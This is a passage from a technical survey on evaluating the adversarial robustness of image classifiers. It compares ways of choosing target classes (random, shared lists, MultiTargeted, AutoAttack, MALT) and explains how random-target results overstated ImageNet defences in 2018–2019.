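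The rule for choosing the target class can change how much a defence appears to help. Carlini and Wagner also attacked networks that used defensive distillation, which trains a second network on the first one's output probabilities. On MNIST, the $L_2$ distance to the easiest target rose by 25%, from 1.36 to 1.7, while the distance to the hardest rose by 12%, from 2.60 to 2.9. Their attacks still reached every target, and they concluded that the defence added almost no value.

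### What a sample of targets can estimate

An average over all target classes doesn't require attacking all of them. If an evaluator draws one random wrong class for each of $n$ random images, the share of hits is an unbiased estimate of the average target hit rate $h$. Its standard error is

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{h(1-h)}{n}}$$

The standard error of the hit rate $h$ is largest when $h$ is 50%. With 1,000 images, it is 1.6 percentage points at that hit rate and 0.4 points at a hit rate of 2%. The formula doesn't include the number of classes, so a random-target test on 1,000 ImageNet images is as precise as one on 1,000 MNIST images with the same hit rate.

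Trying more random targets on the same images may improve the estimate only slightly. Suppose that, for each image, the attack could reach either every wrong class or none. After testing one target on an image, testing another 99 would add no information, but testing new images would. Extra targets are more useful when most images have some reachable classes and some unreachable ones.

Sampling is much worse at finding the easiest or hardest class. A random draw of 100 of the 999 wrong ImageNet classes includes the easiest one only 10% of the time, and on average the easiest class in the draw is about the tenth easiest overall. The same applies to the hardest class, so a sample makes the easiest target look too hard and the hardest look too easy.

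This matters most for classifiers with few reachable classes. Suppose that an image has ten of them. The probability that 100 random targets include none of them is

$$\prod_{i=0}^{9}\frac{899-i}{999-i}\approx 0.35$$

If an attack can reach only ten of the 999 wrong classes for an ImageNet image, an evaluator who tries 100 different random targets will miss all ten, and call the image robust, about 35% of the time. This is true even if the attack never fails on a reachable class. A 95% chance of drawing at least one of the ten takes about 260 random targets, or about 950 if only one class is reachable. The problem doesn't arise on MNIST because there are only nine wrong classes to try.

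The standard error above also assumes a separate random target for each image. Some studies instead use a few target classes and aim every image at each of them. Their estimates depend on which classes are used, and adding images can't remove that source of error.

### A shared list of targets

When researchers compare attacks using random targets, one attack may get easier targets than another. *Feature Space Targeted Attacks by Statistic Alignment* (2021) attributes fluctuating transfer results to random targets and assigns targets by confidence rank instead. For instance, each image's target can be the class with its second-highest confidence. Classes of higher rank gave better results, so a study using this rule has to report the rank.

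Another solution is to give everyone the same image–target pairs. The most common set comes from the 2017 NIPS contest that Kurakin and colleagues organized. They collected new images compatible with the ImageNet classes, labelled them with a pretrained classifier and checked the labels by hand. Entrants got a development set of 1,000 images, and the organizers kept another 5,000 secret for the final scores. In the targeted track, each program received a target class with every image.

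Later researchers adopted the contest's 1,000-image set. *Enhancing the Self-Universality for Transferable Targeted Attacks* (2022) uses its images and target labels with a perturbation budget of 16 on the 0-to-255 scale, and *Logit Margin Matters* (2023) uses it to compare transfer attacks. *SCOOTER* (2025), a framework for having people judge adversarial images, describes the set as the most common choice among ImageNet-like alternatives.

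A shared list makes comparisons between attacks more precise. If two attacks each succeed on 50% of separate random samples of 1,000 pairs, the difference between them has a standard error of 2.2 points. On the same 1,000 pairs, the attacks tend to succeed and fail together, which reduces the standard error. The attacks must still use the same budget and classifier. The original contest drew its budget at random from 4, 8, 12 and 16 for each batch of 100 images, so its scores aren't comparable with later results at a fixed 16.

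The list is much less useful for studying particular classes. ImageNet has 999,000 possible pairs of true class and wrong class, and 1,000 images with one target each cover at most 0.1% of them. Each class is the target about once on average, so a single success or failure is very weak evidence of how hard that class is to target. *SCOOTER* rejects the image set partly because it contains watermarked and otherwise modified pictures, and because reused images may include some that the classifier gets wrong before any attack.

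Some recent studies use more than one rule for choosing the target class. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2024), for example, reports transfer rates separately for random targets and for the most difficult target, so readers can see whether an improvement depends on easy targets.

### Which classes are hard to reach

Xu, Dai and colleagues (2025) report success rates for individual target classes in *One Surrogate to Fool Them All*. Their attack, UnivIntruder, builds one pattern for each target class and adds it to every image. They train the pattern on CLIP, a public model that matches images with text, and test it on other networks. The perturbation budget is 32/255. Each comparison covers five target classes, and the rates are averages over several types of network.

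| Dataset | Number of classes | Lowest target hit rate | Highest target hit rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | Dog, 90.05% | Truck, 98.45% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | Road, 40.5% | Bicycle, 93.6% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | Labrador retriever, 23.0% | Hen, 69.7% |

The main experiments used class 8 as the target in every dataset, which is "hen" on ImageNet and "bicycle" on CIFAR-100. Each was the easiest of the five targets tested on its dataset. Xu and colleagues' headline ImageNet success rate of 85.1% is for a MobileNet network with "hen" as the target, and the rate was 24.9% with "Labrador retriever".

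The average over the five ImageNet classes is 58.6%, with a standard deviation of 20 points between classes. If the five classes were chosen at random, the standard error of that average would be about 9 points, no matter how many images the test used. Choosing a random target for each image would give a much more precise estimate, but UnivIntruder needs a new pattern for every class.

Xu and colleagues think some classes are hard to target because classifiers recognize them by features, such as color, that a small perturbation can't easily imitate. Similar classes may also make a target harder to reach. As a target, "Labrador retriever" was among the network's top five classes for 63.4% of attacked images but ranked first for only 23.0%. The attack often moved the image close to the target, but another class, perhaps another breed of dog, scored higher.

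A class that is hard to target on one network can be easy on another. The "road" pattern succeeded on 14.6% of CIFAR-100 images with ResNets, a common type of convolutional network, and on 93.1% with vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. On ImageNet, the success rate for "jeans" ranged from 41.5% to 88.9% between two families of convolutional networks. A list of hard classes from one network may therefore be a poor guide to another.

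The true class of the image matters too. *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer When the Source and Target Models Have No Label Space Overlap?* (2021) found that the best starting class changed with the target. Pictures of monkeys, for instance, worked well for some targets but not all. On MNIST, Carlini and Wagner identified turning a 7 into a 6 as the worst case in their examples. MNIST has only 90 pairs of true and target classes, so an evaluator can report a success rate for each.

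*Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models* proposes predicting the difficulty of a pair from the names of its classes. Language models, or CLIP, turn each name into a vector. The most similar name to the true class becomes the easy target and the least similar becomes the hard one. The paper tests this on the 2017 contest images with three ImageNet networks. These are the results for ResNet50V2 with targets from CLIP:

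| Attack | Hit rate, most similar | Hit rate, least similar | Label changed, most similar | Label changed, least similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini–Wagner | 26% | 1% | 26% | 1% |
| Single-step gradient | 12% | 0% | 90% | 92% |
| SPSA, which estimates gradients | 23% | 0% | 94% | 93% |
| PGD with momentum | 94% | 80% | 98% | 98% |
| PGD | 99% | 99% | 99% | 100% |

For the single-step attack and SPSA, the rule for choosing the target determines whether the attack ever reaches it but barely affects how often the label changes. For PGD, the rule makes no visible difference. The original Carlini–Wagner attack reached every target on ImageNet, so a hit rate of 1% suggests that the settings were too weak. The gap between 26% and 1% may be due more to those settings than to the classes.

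The class with the least similar name also isn't the hardest target for the network. Measured by the network's own weights, the CLIP targets that the paper presents as a worst case are only slightly further from the true class than random ones. The paper ranks classes by their similarity in those weights, on a scale where a random class would average about 0.5, and its least similar targets from CLIP average at most 0.57 on any of the three networks. PGD hit nearly all of these targets, so a higher average would have appeared in the results.

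## Using a few targets in place of all of them

To measure robust accuracy, an evaluator only needs to know whether the classifier gives any wrong label within the budget. Targeting each of the 999 wrong ImageNet classes tests this thoroughly, but most evaluators target a handful and count any wrong label as a success. The targets only direct the search, so the result is an untargeted success rate and can't be used as a target hit rate.

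### One target per restart

Untargeted PGD often maximises the difference between the highest wrong logit and the true class's logit, $\max_{i\ne y} z_i - z_y$, which is positive when the classifier gives a wrong label. At each step, the attack pushes towards whichever wrong class is highest at that moment. Gowal and colleagues keep PGD but change the loss from one restart to the next. Their attack, MultiTargeted, works like this:

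1. Rank the wrong classes by their logits on the original image. Keep the top $T$, or all $K-1$ if there is enough compute.
2. Take one of these classes, $t$, and start from a random point inside the budget.
3. Take a fixed number of PGD steps that raise $z_t - z_y$.
4. Stop if the classifier outputs any wrong class. Otherwise, go back to step 2 with the next class.
5. After the last class, go through the list again with new random starts if any restarts remain.

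The loss includes only classes $t$ and $y$. This is enough for an untargeted attack, because the classifier can't output $y$ once $z_t$ is higher than $z_y$. A third class may still have the highest logit, so a successful image doesn't necessarily get the target label.

Gowal and colleagues' one-dimensional example, in which two restarts of ordinary PGD succeed 75% of the time, shows why separate targets help. Suppose that the attack can change a single input by $\delta$, between $-1$ and $1$, and that the two wrong classes have these logit differences:

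$$z_1-z_0=-1+0.5\,\delta,\qquad z_2-z_0=-1-2\,\delta$$

Class 0 is the true class. An attack can't reach class 1, because $z_1-z_0$ is still $-0.5$ at $\delta=1$, but it can reach class 2, because $z_2-z_0$ is $+1$ at $\delta=-1$. To the right of zero, class 1 has a higher logit than class 2, so ordinary PGD starting there moves right and gets stuck at $\delta=1$. Half of all random starts are on that side, so two starts both fail with probability $0.5^2$, or 25%. MultiTargeted uses one restart to raise $z_1-z_0$, which fails. It uses the other to raise $z_2-z_0$, which moves left from any starting point and succeeds.

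Gowal and colleagues also give a harder case, in which ordinary PGD with two restarts succeeds only 25% of the time. Each restart then has about a 13% chance of success, so PGD would need 21 restarts to reach a 95% chance, while MultiTargeted still needs two.

The same argument works for any number of inputs and classes, as long as the classifier is linear. Each difference $z_t-z_y$ is then a flat slope, and an attack that keeps climbing reaches its highest point from any start. Under an $L_\infty$ budget, and ignoring the limits on pixel values, the height of that point is

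$$\big(z_t-z_y\big)(x)+\epsilon\,\lVert\nabla z_t-\nabla z_y\rVert_1 .$$

Ordinary PGD climbs the surface formed by the highest of several slopes at each point, which can have several separate peaks. Gowal and colleagues prove that MultiTargeted always finds the best attack within $K-1$ restarts if the classifier is linear throughout the budget and the set of allowed images is convex. A set is convex if it contains the straight line between any two of its points, as the usual $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ budgets do.

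The guarantee requires nine restarts on MNIST and 999 on ImageNet. If the evaluator keeps only the top $T$ classes, the guarantee no longer holds, even for a linear classifier, because the only reachable class may rank lower.

### Where it helps

Gowal and colleagues gave both attacks the same total number of steps, so MultiTargeted had fewer restarts for each class. They tuned ordinary PGD separately for each network but used fixed settings for MultiTargeted, which if anything favours ordinary PGD. The table gives robust accuracy, so a lower number means a stronger attack.

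| Network | Budget | Total restarts | Ordinary PGD | MultiTargeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Mądry and colleagues | 0.3 | 1,800 | 88.21% | 88.43% |
| MNIST, a smaller network | 0.3 | 180 | 74.13% | 73.56% |
| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues | 8/255 | 180 | 44.51% | 44.05% |
| CIFAR-10, trained with TRADES | 0.031 | 180 | 53.70% | 53.07% |

TRADES is a form of adversarial training. On the first MNIST network, ordinary PGD broke 22 more of the 10,000 test images than MultiTargeted. On the two CIFAR-10 networks, MultiTargeted broke 46 and 63 more than PGD. A third attack alternates between the losses of these two. Counting an image as broken if any of the three attacks broke it lowered the accuracy of each network by at most another 0.03 percentage points.

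On CIFAR-10, extra restarts barely helped ordinary PGD. For the Mądry network, one restart per class with MultiTargeted worked better than hundreds of restarts of ordinary PGD. Gowal and colleagues think some images have a reachable class that a random start is very unlikely to lead to, as in the example with a 13% chance.

They also attacked three ImageNet networks with a budget of 16/255, using the first 1,000 test images. MultiTargeted was stronger on all three once it used at least two of the 999 possible target classes. Two of the networks came from the same earlier study, and one of them had extra blocks to remove noise from its internal features. These two differed in robust accuracy under ordinary PGD but were about equal under MultiTargeted.

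The earlier study found the denoising network more robust to attacks with random targets. Both findings can be true. Gowal and colleagues suggest that an attack can move each image into fewer classes on this network, which would lower the success rate of random-target attacks but not necessarily of untargeted ones.

### Local linearity

Gowal and colleagues attribute the difference between MNIST and the other datasets to how close each network is to linear within the budget. In a linear classifier, the gradient of each logit is the same at every point. To measure closeness to linear, they collected gradients at 100 random points within the budget around each of ten test images and calculated how closely those gradients fit a few shared directions. The CIFAR-10 networks were closer to linear than the MNIST networks, and the smaller MNIST network was closer than the two larger ones.

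The smaller network is the best evidence for this explanation, because it has the same dataset and budget as the others. With 180 restarts, MultiTargeted beat ordinary PGD there by 0.57 points. On a larger network that Gowal and colleagues also trained, MultiTargeted was 0.98 points worse. When a network is far from linear, even a single difference $z_t-z_y$ can have many peaks, and splitting the restarts between nine classes leaves fewer for each. Raising the restarts per class from 20 to 180 nearly closed the gap on the larger network but took nine times the computation.

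This comparison covers only a few networks, and the smaller one is also much less robust, which could affect the result in other ways. The budget may also be part of the reason. An MNIST attack can change each pixel by 0.3, about ten times the limit on CIFAR-10, so a linear approximation has to hold over a much wider range.

Adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked images, tends to make classifiers closer to linear around the training images. Separate targets should therefore work well on many of the networks that people most want to evaluate. These networks also have few classes that an attack can reach from many images, which makes ordinary PGD more likely to follow the wrong class.

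### AutoAttack's nine targets

AutoAttack combines two attacks that aim at particular classes with two that don't. Croce and Hein chose attacks that work in different ways, so that one might succeed where another fails:

- The first is APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. It runs once for 100 steps with untargeted cross-entropy loss.
- The second is APGD again, with 100 steps towards each of nine target classes. Its loss divides $z_t-z_y$ by the gap between the highest logit and the average of the third and fourth highest, so that multiplying every logit by the same number has no effect.
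- The third is the targeted version of FAB, with the same number of targets and steps.
- The last is Square Attack, which makes up to 5,000 random changes.

APGD begins with steps of $2\epsilon$, the full width of the allowed perturbation range. At set points during the run, it halves the step size if fewer than three-quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving. It then continues from the best image so far. The evaluator doesn't have to choose a step size, and a poor choice is a common cause of weak attacks.

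Both targeted attacks target the nine wrong classes with the highest logits on the original image. Nine covers every wrong class on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but only 0.9% of the wrong classes on ImageNet. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail to change its label.

In Croce and Hein's results for one adversarially trained network per dataset, the suite works differently on MNIST (with a budget of 0.3) than on ImageNet (with a budget of 4/255).

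| Attack | Target classes | Robust accuracy, MNIST | Robust accuracy, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | None | 90.57% | 31.0% |
| APGD, targeted | 9 | 90.57% | 27.7% |
| FAB, targeted | 9 | 93.69% | 28.4% |
| Square Attack | None | 88.56% | 46.8% |
| All four | | 88.50% | 27.6% |

On ImageNet, adding the other three attacks to targeted APGD breaks only one more image in 1,000. On MNIST, Square Attack, which uses neither targets nor gradients, was the strongest attack or tied for strongest on all nine networks that Croce and Hein tested, even though the targeted attacks covered every wrong class.

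They also compared nine runs of targeted APGD with five random restarts of an untargeted version that used the same kind of loss. The targeted version gave lower robust accuracy in 35 of 36 tests on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. On the ImageNet network in the table, robust accuracy was 27.7% under the targeted version and 32.0% under the untargeted one, and on one CIFAR-10 network the difference was more than 12 points. Some of the improvement may come from the extra runs. But on MNIST the untargeted version gave lower robust accuracy on six of the nine networks despite having fewer runs, which fits Gowal and colleagues' explanation.

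AutoAttack targets every wrong class on MNIST but still misses some images that can be attacked successfully. On the MNIST network in the table, Gowal and colleagues' ordinary PGD lowered accuracy to 88.21%. It therefore broke at least 29 images that AutoAttack missed, although it used about 370 times as many passes per image as AutoAttack's maximum.

Croce and Hein found large errors in published evaluations. They ran AutoAttack on 49 deterministic networks from earlier papers and got a lower robust accuracy than those papers reported for all but one network. For 13 of the networks, the difference was more than ten percentage points.

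### Ranking classes by distance

A high logit doesn't necessarily mean that a class is easy to reach. Melamed and colleagues designed MALT to choose better targets by also considering how quickly each logit changes. For a wrong class $t$, the score is

$$s_t=\frac{z_y-z_t}{\lVert\nabla z_t-\nabla z_y\rVert}$$

The numerator is the gap between the two logits, which the attack has to close. The denominator is how fast that gap closes when the image moves in the best direction. For a linear classifier, the ratio is exactly the $L_2$ distance to the nearest point where the two logits are equal, so the class with the smallest ratio is the nearest one.

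Suppose that a linear classifier has two inputs, both zero for the original image, and these logits:

$$z_y=5,\qquad z_A=4+0.5\,x_1,\qquad z_B=2+3\,x_2$$

Class A is the highest-scoring wrong class. Its logit is 1 below the correct class's and rises by 0.5 per unit, so the image has to move 2 units to reach it. Class B's logit is 3 below but rises by 3 per unit, so 1 unit is enough. With a budget of 1.5, an attack can reach only class B. If it tried only the highest-scoring wrong class, it would fail and the image would look robust.

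On ImageNet, MALT takes the 100 wrong classes with the highest logits, computes a gradient for each, and sorts the classes by score. It then runs targeted APGD on the nine nearest classes, stopping at the first success. It doesn't run AutoAttack's other three attacks.

The score is exact only for linear classifiers and $L_2$ distance. Melamed and colleagues tested MALT under $L_\infty$ budgets. For a linear classifier, the exact denominator would then be the $L_1$ norm of the gradient difference (the sum of its absolute values). Classes whose gradients are spread over many pixels are closer under $L_\infty$ than their $L_2$ score indicates.

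For real networks, the ranking also depends on the gradients staying roughly the same between the original image and the adversarial one. Melamed and colleagues prove a result of this kind for a two-layer network whose training images all lie in a lower-dimensional space, when the attack moves at right angles to that space. They also measured how much the gradient changed in two robust networks, one trained on CIFAR-100 and one on ImageNet. It changed very little in random directions and more in the direction an attack would take, where small deviations add up.

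The approximation may be worst for the images where the choice of target matters most. In one of Melamed and colleagues' examples, where AutoAttack fails and MALT succeeds, the logits change less linearly than for easier images. Melamed and colleagues conjecture that this is because an adversarial example is hard to find for that image, but leave the question to future research.

### What MALT found on ImageNet

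Melamed and colleagues compared MALT with AutoAttack on five robust ImageNet networks, using 5,000 test images and a perturbation budget of 4/255. The last column gives the difference in accuracy as a number of images.

| Network | AutoAttack | MALT | Extra images MALT broke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-L | 59.90% | 59.84% | 3 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 58.88% | 58.82% | 3 |
| ConvNeXt-L, second version | 57.96% | 57.94% | 1 |
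| Swin-B | 56.56% | 56.54% | 1 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 56.52% | 56.48% | 2 |

Across the five networks, MALT broke every image that AutoAttack broke, plus ten more. In two of Melamed and colleagues' examples, it succeeded by targeting the classes with the 18th and 52nd highest logits, which AutoAttack never targets, so the nine classes with the highest logits can leave out a useful target. But the ten extra images were less than 0.1% of the 14,491 that AutoAttack left unbroken.

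MALT's ranking was also better than ordering by logits at putting the easiest target first. On one ImageNet network, a larger share of its successful attacks came from the top of the list. This saves time because the attack stops once it succeeds, but it doesn't lower robust accuracy if both rankings eventually lead to a success.

Melamed and colleagues then computed the extra gradients needed to score all 1,000 classes on Swin-L, instead of the top 100, and got the same robust accuracy of 59.84%. Considering more candidates didn't help, given MALT's way of scoring them. But MALT still attacked only nine classes per image, so the test doesn't show what would happen if an attack tried the other 990.

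### The classes that neither attack tried

Picking nine classes by logits and picking them by distance led to almost the same robust accuracy, which is good evidence that the choice matters little for these networks, budgets and attacks. If many surviving images had a reachable class that was close by MALT's measure but outside the top nine logits, MALT would have broken many more than ten.

The evidence is much weaker for a class that looks distant on the original image but becomes reachable as the image changes. Both rankings use only the original image, and both attacks then run the same 100-step APGD, so the two attacks could easily miss the same images.

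Although MALT broke only ten extra images, many more could be breakable, as an extreme case shows. Suppose that some of AutoAttack's 14,491 survivors have exactly one reachable class, that it could be any of the 990 classes outside the top nine, and that MALT's score does not help identify it. Even if all nine of MALT's targets were new, they would include the reachable class less than 1% of the time. About 8% of the survivors could then have such a class, and MALT would still be expected to break only ten. Counting all of those survivors as broken would lower robust accuracy by more than four points.

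The true error is probably much smaller, because MALT's score does help predict which classes an attack can reach. But measuring the error directly requires attacking the other classes, and Melamed and colleagues don't report doing so. A random sample of the surviving images would be enough. If an evaluator attacked the remaining 990 classes for 300 of these images and never succeeded, then with 95% confidence this attack could succeed on at most about 1% of the survivors. For Swin-L, that is about 0.6 points of robust accuracy. With a 100-step attack, the test would take about 59 million passes, roughly a fifth more than AutoAttack needs for 5,000 images in the worst case.

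### The standard in 2026

AutoAttack is still the standard test. *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard for robust classifiers, uses it to rank entries. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) calls it the leaderboard's current standard tool, and Scionis and colleagues, who propose a replacement, call it the de facto standard. *RobustBench* also accepts results from adaptive attacks (attacks designed for a particular defence), especially when AutoAttack appears to overestimate robustness.

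Some evaluations rely mainly on other attacks and report AutoAttack alongside them. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) combines a single-step gradient attack with PGD, then compares the results with AutoAttack's. It also mentions earlier criticism that the changes AutoAttack makes to images are easy to detect and that its results depend on image resolution.

Plain PGD remains a poor substitute for AutoAttack. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) gives results for both attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images, with a budget of 4/255. For the eleven networks in its supplementary comparison with the lowest accuracy under 100-step PGD, accuracy was 2.3 to 6.0 points lower under AutoAttack. The size of the drop varied enough to change the order of some networks. One had 48.4% accuracy under PGD and 42.4% under AutoAttack, while another had 46.0% and 43.1%. The difference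 of seven images under AutoAttack is too small to show which network is more robust, but PGD alone would have given the first a misleading lead of 2.4 points. AutoAttack differs from PGD in several ways, so its use of targets may account for only part of the drop.

Newer attacks have found few additional failures under $L_\infty$ budgets. Xie and colleagues combined targeted APGD with an attack that uses a different loss. On 11 ImageNet networks, the combination gave robust accuracies 0.03 to 0.09 points below AutoAttack's, in a quarter of the time. It still targets nine classes, so its agreement with AutoAttack is also weak evidence about the other classes.

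Scionis and colleagues' replacement searches for the smallest change that fools the classifier, which gives robust accuracy at every budget instead of just one. They started with a pool of attacks that included untargeted runs, random restarts and runs at the nine highest-scoring wrong classes, and let an algorithm choose how many passes to spend on each. With 12,000 passes per image, the algorithm made these choices:

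| Norm | Passes on restarts | Passes on targeted runs |
|---|---|---|
| $L_\infty$ | 8,700 | 100 |
| $L_2$ | 4,000 | 4,700 |

The $L_\infty$ row looks surprising because targets helped in nearly every test outside MNIST in Croce and Hein's results. But the two studies used different attacks, and Scionis and colleagues' algorithm searched for the largest average improvement per pass over 17 networks. It also couldn't give more passes to a lower-ranked target than to the one above it, so it could try a useful fifth target only by also running the first four. The result shows only that restarts were a better use of passes in this pool, not that targets are useless under $L_\infty$.

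On 13 networks that the algorithm hadn't used, AutoAttack was still stronger under $L_\infty$, with robust accuracy 0.2 points lower on average, but the new combination was stronger under $L_2$ by an average of 1.5 points. On three of the five ImageNet networks in this group, it brought $L_2$ robust accuracy 3.9 to 4.8 points below AutoAttack's. Neither suite targets classes outside the top nine, so this improvement didn't come from a longer list of targets, and AutoAttack can miss dozens of breakable images in 1,000 because of how it searches.

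Researchers have also begun to test the attacks themselves. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (2025) uses AttackBench, which gives each attack the same number of passes and compares its result with the best result from any tested attack. Scionis and colleagues use the same kind of reference. This comparison can identify a weak attack, but it can't detect a reachable class that every tested attack missed.

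## Why ImageNet studies report untargeted success

Studies of ImageNet defences now mostly report how networks perform against untargeted attacks, whereas in 2018 researchers commonly tested them with random targets. The change affected conclusions as well as numbers, because some networks that withstood random targets fairly well classified very few images correctly when the attack could aim for any wrong class.

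### Cost, definition and comparison

The most practical reason is computing time. Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization*, targeted every wrong class on CIFAR-10 but omitted this test on ImageNet because it could take several days even on 50 GPUs. Their attack takes 200 steps from each of 20 random starts. With 1,000 ImageNet images and 999 wrong classes, this requires about 4 billion steps, compared with 4 million for the untargeted version. The CIFAR-10 test used ten times as many images but needed at most 360 million steps per network.

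Evaluators prefer an untargeted attack to one with a single random target because of how robust accuracy is defined. Both attacks take the same number of steps, so computation explains only why evaluators don't attack every class. *RobustBench* defines robust accuracy as the share of images that a classifier labels correctly under every change within the budget. An image therefore fails if any allowed change produces any wrong label, and an attack aimed at one of the 999 wrong classes tests only a small part of this condition.

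Authors also want results that they can compare with earlier ones. *SoK* (2024), a survey of attacks, compares published results on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 for untargeted attacks only, so it cannot include a paper that reports only targeted success. But the test that makes results comparable depends on what earlier papers used. In 2018, comparability was a reason to test new defences against attacks with random targets, because the defences they had to beat had been tested that way.

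Studies that test an attack on a different model from the one used to create it have another reason to report untargeted success: targeted success is often low in these tests, as it was in the 2017 contest.

### Advice for attackers, applied to defences

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine recent defences. They ran untargeted attacks on the whole MNIST and CIFAR-10 test sets. On ImageNet, they gave each of 1,000 random images a random target and reported the attack's success rate as well as the accuracy. They considered targeted success more meaningful on ImageNet because an untargeted attack might only change the predicted label to a similar class.

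Using targeted attacks makes sense for someone trying to break a defence, because making a model predict a randomly chosen class is harder than causing any error. But for someone proposing a defence, as Athalye and colleagues say, it is harder to argue robustness to untargeted attacks than to targeted ones.

*Adversarial Logit Pairing* nevertheless cites them as its reason for using targeted attacks on ImageNet, both to train the defence and to test it. Engstrom and colleagues objected that the recommendation applies to evaluating attacks, not to training a network or showing that a defence is secure. Adversarial training is supposed to find the change that most raises the loss for the true class. A targeted attack looks for the change that most lowers the loss for some other class, so training may miss the changes that most raise the true-class loss.

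The choice also makes the defence's results hard to compare between datasets. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* reports 96.4% accuracy on MNIST, using the untargeted attack settings of Mądry and colleagues, and 27.9% on ImageNet under targeted attack. The difference therefore reflects the kind of attack as well as the dataset, the budget and the network.

The main problem with the 27.9% was the small number of attack steps, not the random targets. The figure was the lowest accuracy under a set of attacks on random and least likely classes, and none of these attacks took more than 10 steps. When Engstrom and colleagues ran the released evaluation code with 100 steps instead of the default 20, accuracy fell significantly. Their own attack ran for up to 1,000 steps and left almost no correct labels, with or without a target. The defence had mostly slowed the attack by making the loss around each image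 bumpier, so gradient descent needed more steps to reach the same result.

The retest did not use the same network that produced the 27.9%. The original models were unreleased, and the retest's code, *adversarial logit pairing analysis*, uses ImageNet pictures reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (2018) was less critical, concluding that adversarial logit pairing may add some robustness, but much less than its inventors had claimed.

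### Feature denoising

Later that year, Xie, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, proposed a defence that held up much better against long attacks. They had noticed that a small change to an image produces a lot of noise in a network's internal features, so they added blocks that filter the features. They also trained the whole network on attacked images.

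Their test followed what they called common protocols, citing the two papers above:

- Each of the 50,000 validation images got a target class, drawn uniformly at random.
- PGD could change each pixel by up to 16 on the 0-to-255 scale.
- An image counted as correct only if the classifier still gave the true label. If it didn't, the image counted as an error, whether or not the attack had reached its target.

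The result is an accuracy under targeted attack, like the 27.9% for adversarial logit pairing. Xie and colleagues also used targeted attacks in training, so they tested the networks on the kind of attack they had trained them to resist. The table compares the denoising network with a plain ResNet-152 that had the same adversarial training.

| PGD steps | Plain network | Denoising network | Difference |
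|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.3% | 65.3% | 3.0 points |
| 10 | 52.5% | 55.7% | 3.2 points |
| 2,000 | 39.2% | 42.6% | 3.4 points |

Nearly all of the denoising network's lead over the plain network came from its higher accuracy before the attack. Assuming the attack corrected none of the original mistakes, the denoising network still correctly classified about 65% of the images it first got right after 2,000 steps, compared with 63% for the plain network.

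Xie and colleagues noticed that the attack gained little between 1,000 and 2,000 steps. Running the same attack for more steps had changed the results for adversarial logit pairing, but it probably would not have done so here. It was still unknown how the network would do against an untargeted attack.

### The 2019 retest

Qin and colleagues answered this question for the plain and denoising networks that Xie's team had released, using the same budget of 16/255. They also trained their own versions of both for a budget of 4/255. They tested a third defence of their own, the local linearity regularizer (LLR), which trains the network so that its loss changes almost linearly around each image. To limit computation, they used only the first 1,000 images for testing.

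| Budget | Network | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, untargeted attack | Target hit rate, random target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | Plain | 69.2% | 39.7% | 0.5% |
| 4/255 | Denoising | 69.7% | 38.9% | 0.4% |
| 4/255 | LLR | 72.7% | 47.0% | 0.4% |
| 16/255 | Plain | 64.1% | 6.3% | 40.0% |
| 16/255 | Denoising | 66.8% | 7.5% | 38.0% |
| 16/255 | LLR | 51.2% | 6.1% | 43.8% |

The released denoising network had 42.6% accuracy in the 2,000-step test with random targets and 7.5% under the untargeted attack. The plain network's accuracy fell from 39.2% to 6.3%. The two tests also used different numbers of images and restarts, and Qin and colleagues used a loss based on logits, so removing the target may not explain all of either drop. But a reader who took random-target accuracy for robust accuracy would think either network far more robust than it is.

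### Reading the last column

The last two columns of the original table are easy to misread because "Untargeted" reports accuracy, while "Random-Targeted" has the subheading "Success Rate". Qin and colleagues define success rate as the percentage of attacks in which the classifier outputs the target label. A high number is therefore good for the defender in the untargeted column and good for the attacker in the random-targeted column.

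The numbers support this reading. If the 0.4% for the denoising network were an accuracy, a random-target attack would have made the network misclassify nearly every image, while an untargeted attack with the same steps and restarts left accuracy at 38.9%. Untargeted attacks sometimes do worse than targeted ones in practice, but a gap this large on all three networks would be very hard to explain after 200 steps from 20 starts.

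In the table, the attacker almost never got the chosen label at 4/255 and got it about 40% of the time at 16/255, most often on LLR (43.8%) and least often on the denoising network (38.0%). Misreading these success rates as accuracies reverses both results. The networks would seem helpless at 4/255 and fairly robust at 16/255, where LLR would seem the most robust and the denoising network the least.

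The mistake is especially easy to make with the denoising network, because 38.0% is close to the 42.6% accuracy that Xie and colleagues had reported, and a reader could conclude that the retest roughly confirmed the original result. A claim of robustness should be compared with the 7.5% figure.

### Why the budget matters

At 4/255, the random-target success rates are too similar to distinguish the three networks. The attack reached its target on five of 1,000 images for the plain network and on four for each of the others. The networks differ clearly under the untargeted attack, where LLR's accuracy is 7.3 points higher than the plain network's. At 16/255, by contrast, the networks' counts of correctly classified images under the untargeted attack are within 14 of each other, while the random-target success rates range from 38.0% to 43.8%.

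A hit rate of 0.4% corresponds to an average of about four reachable classes per image, out of 999. This may be somewhat too low, because the attack's loss only raises the target's logit above the true class's, and a third class may have a higher logit than both. Even so, a few reachable classes were enough for the untargeted attack to reduce the denoising network's correct labels at 4/255 from 697 to 389, a loss of 44%. If Qin and colleagues had published only the hit rate, all three defences would have looked almost perfect.

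They also argued that 16/255, then the usual budget on ImageNet, is too large. In their example photograph of a bobsled, the attack erased the curb beside the sled and drew faint shapes on the white background. They doubted that a change people can see so easily is a fair test of robustness. An evaluator using a budget of 4/255, which *RobustBench* later adopted, has much more reason to choose an untargeted attack, because random targets may produce too few successes to compare defences.

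### How much an untargeted attack can miss

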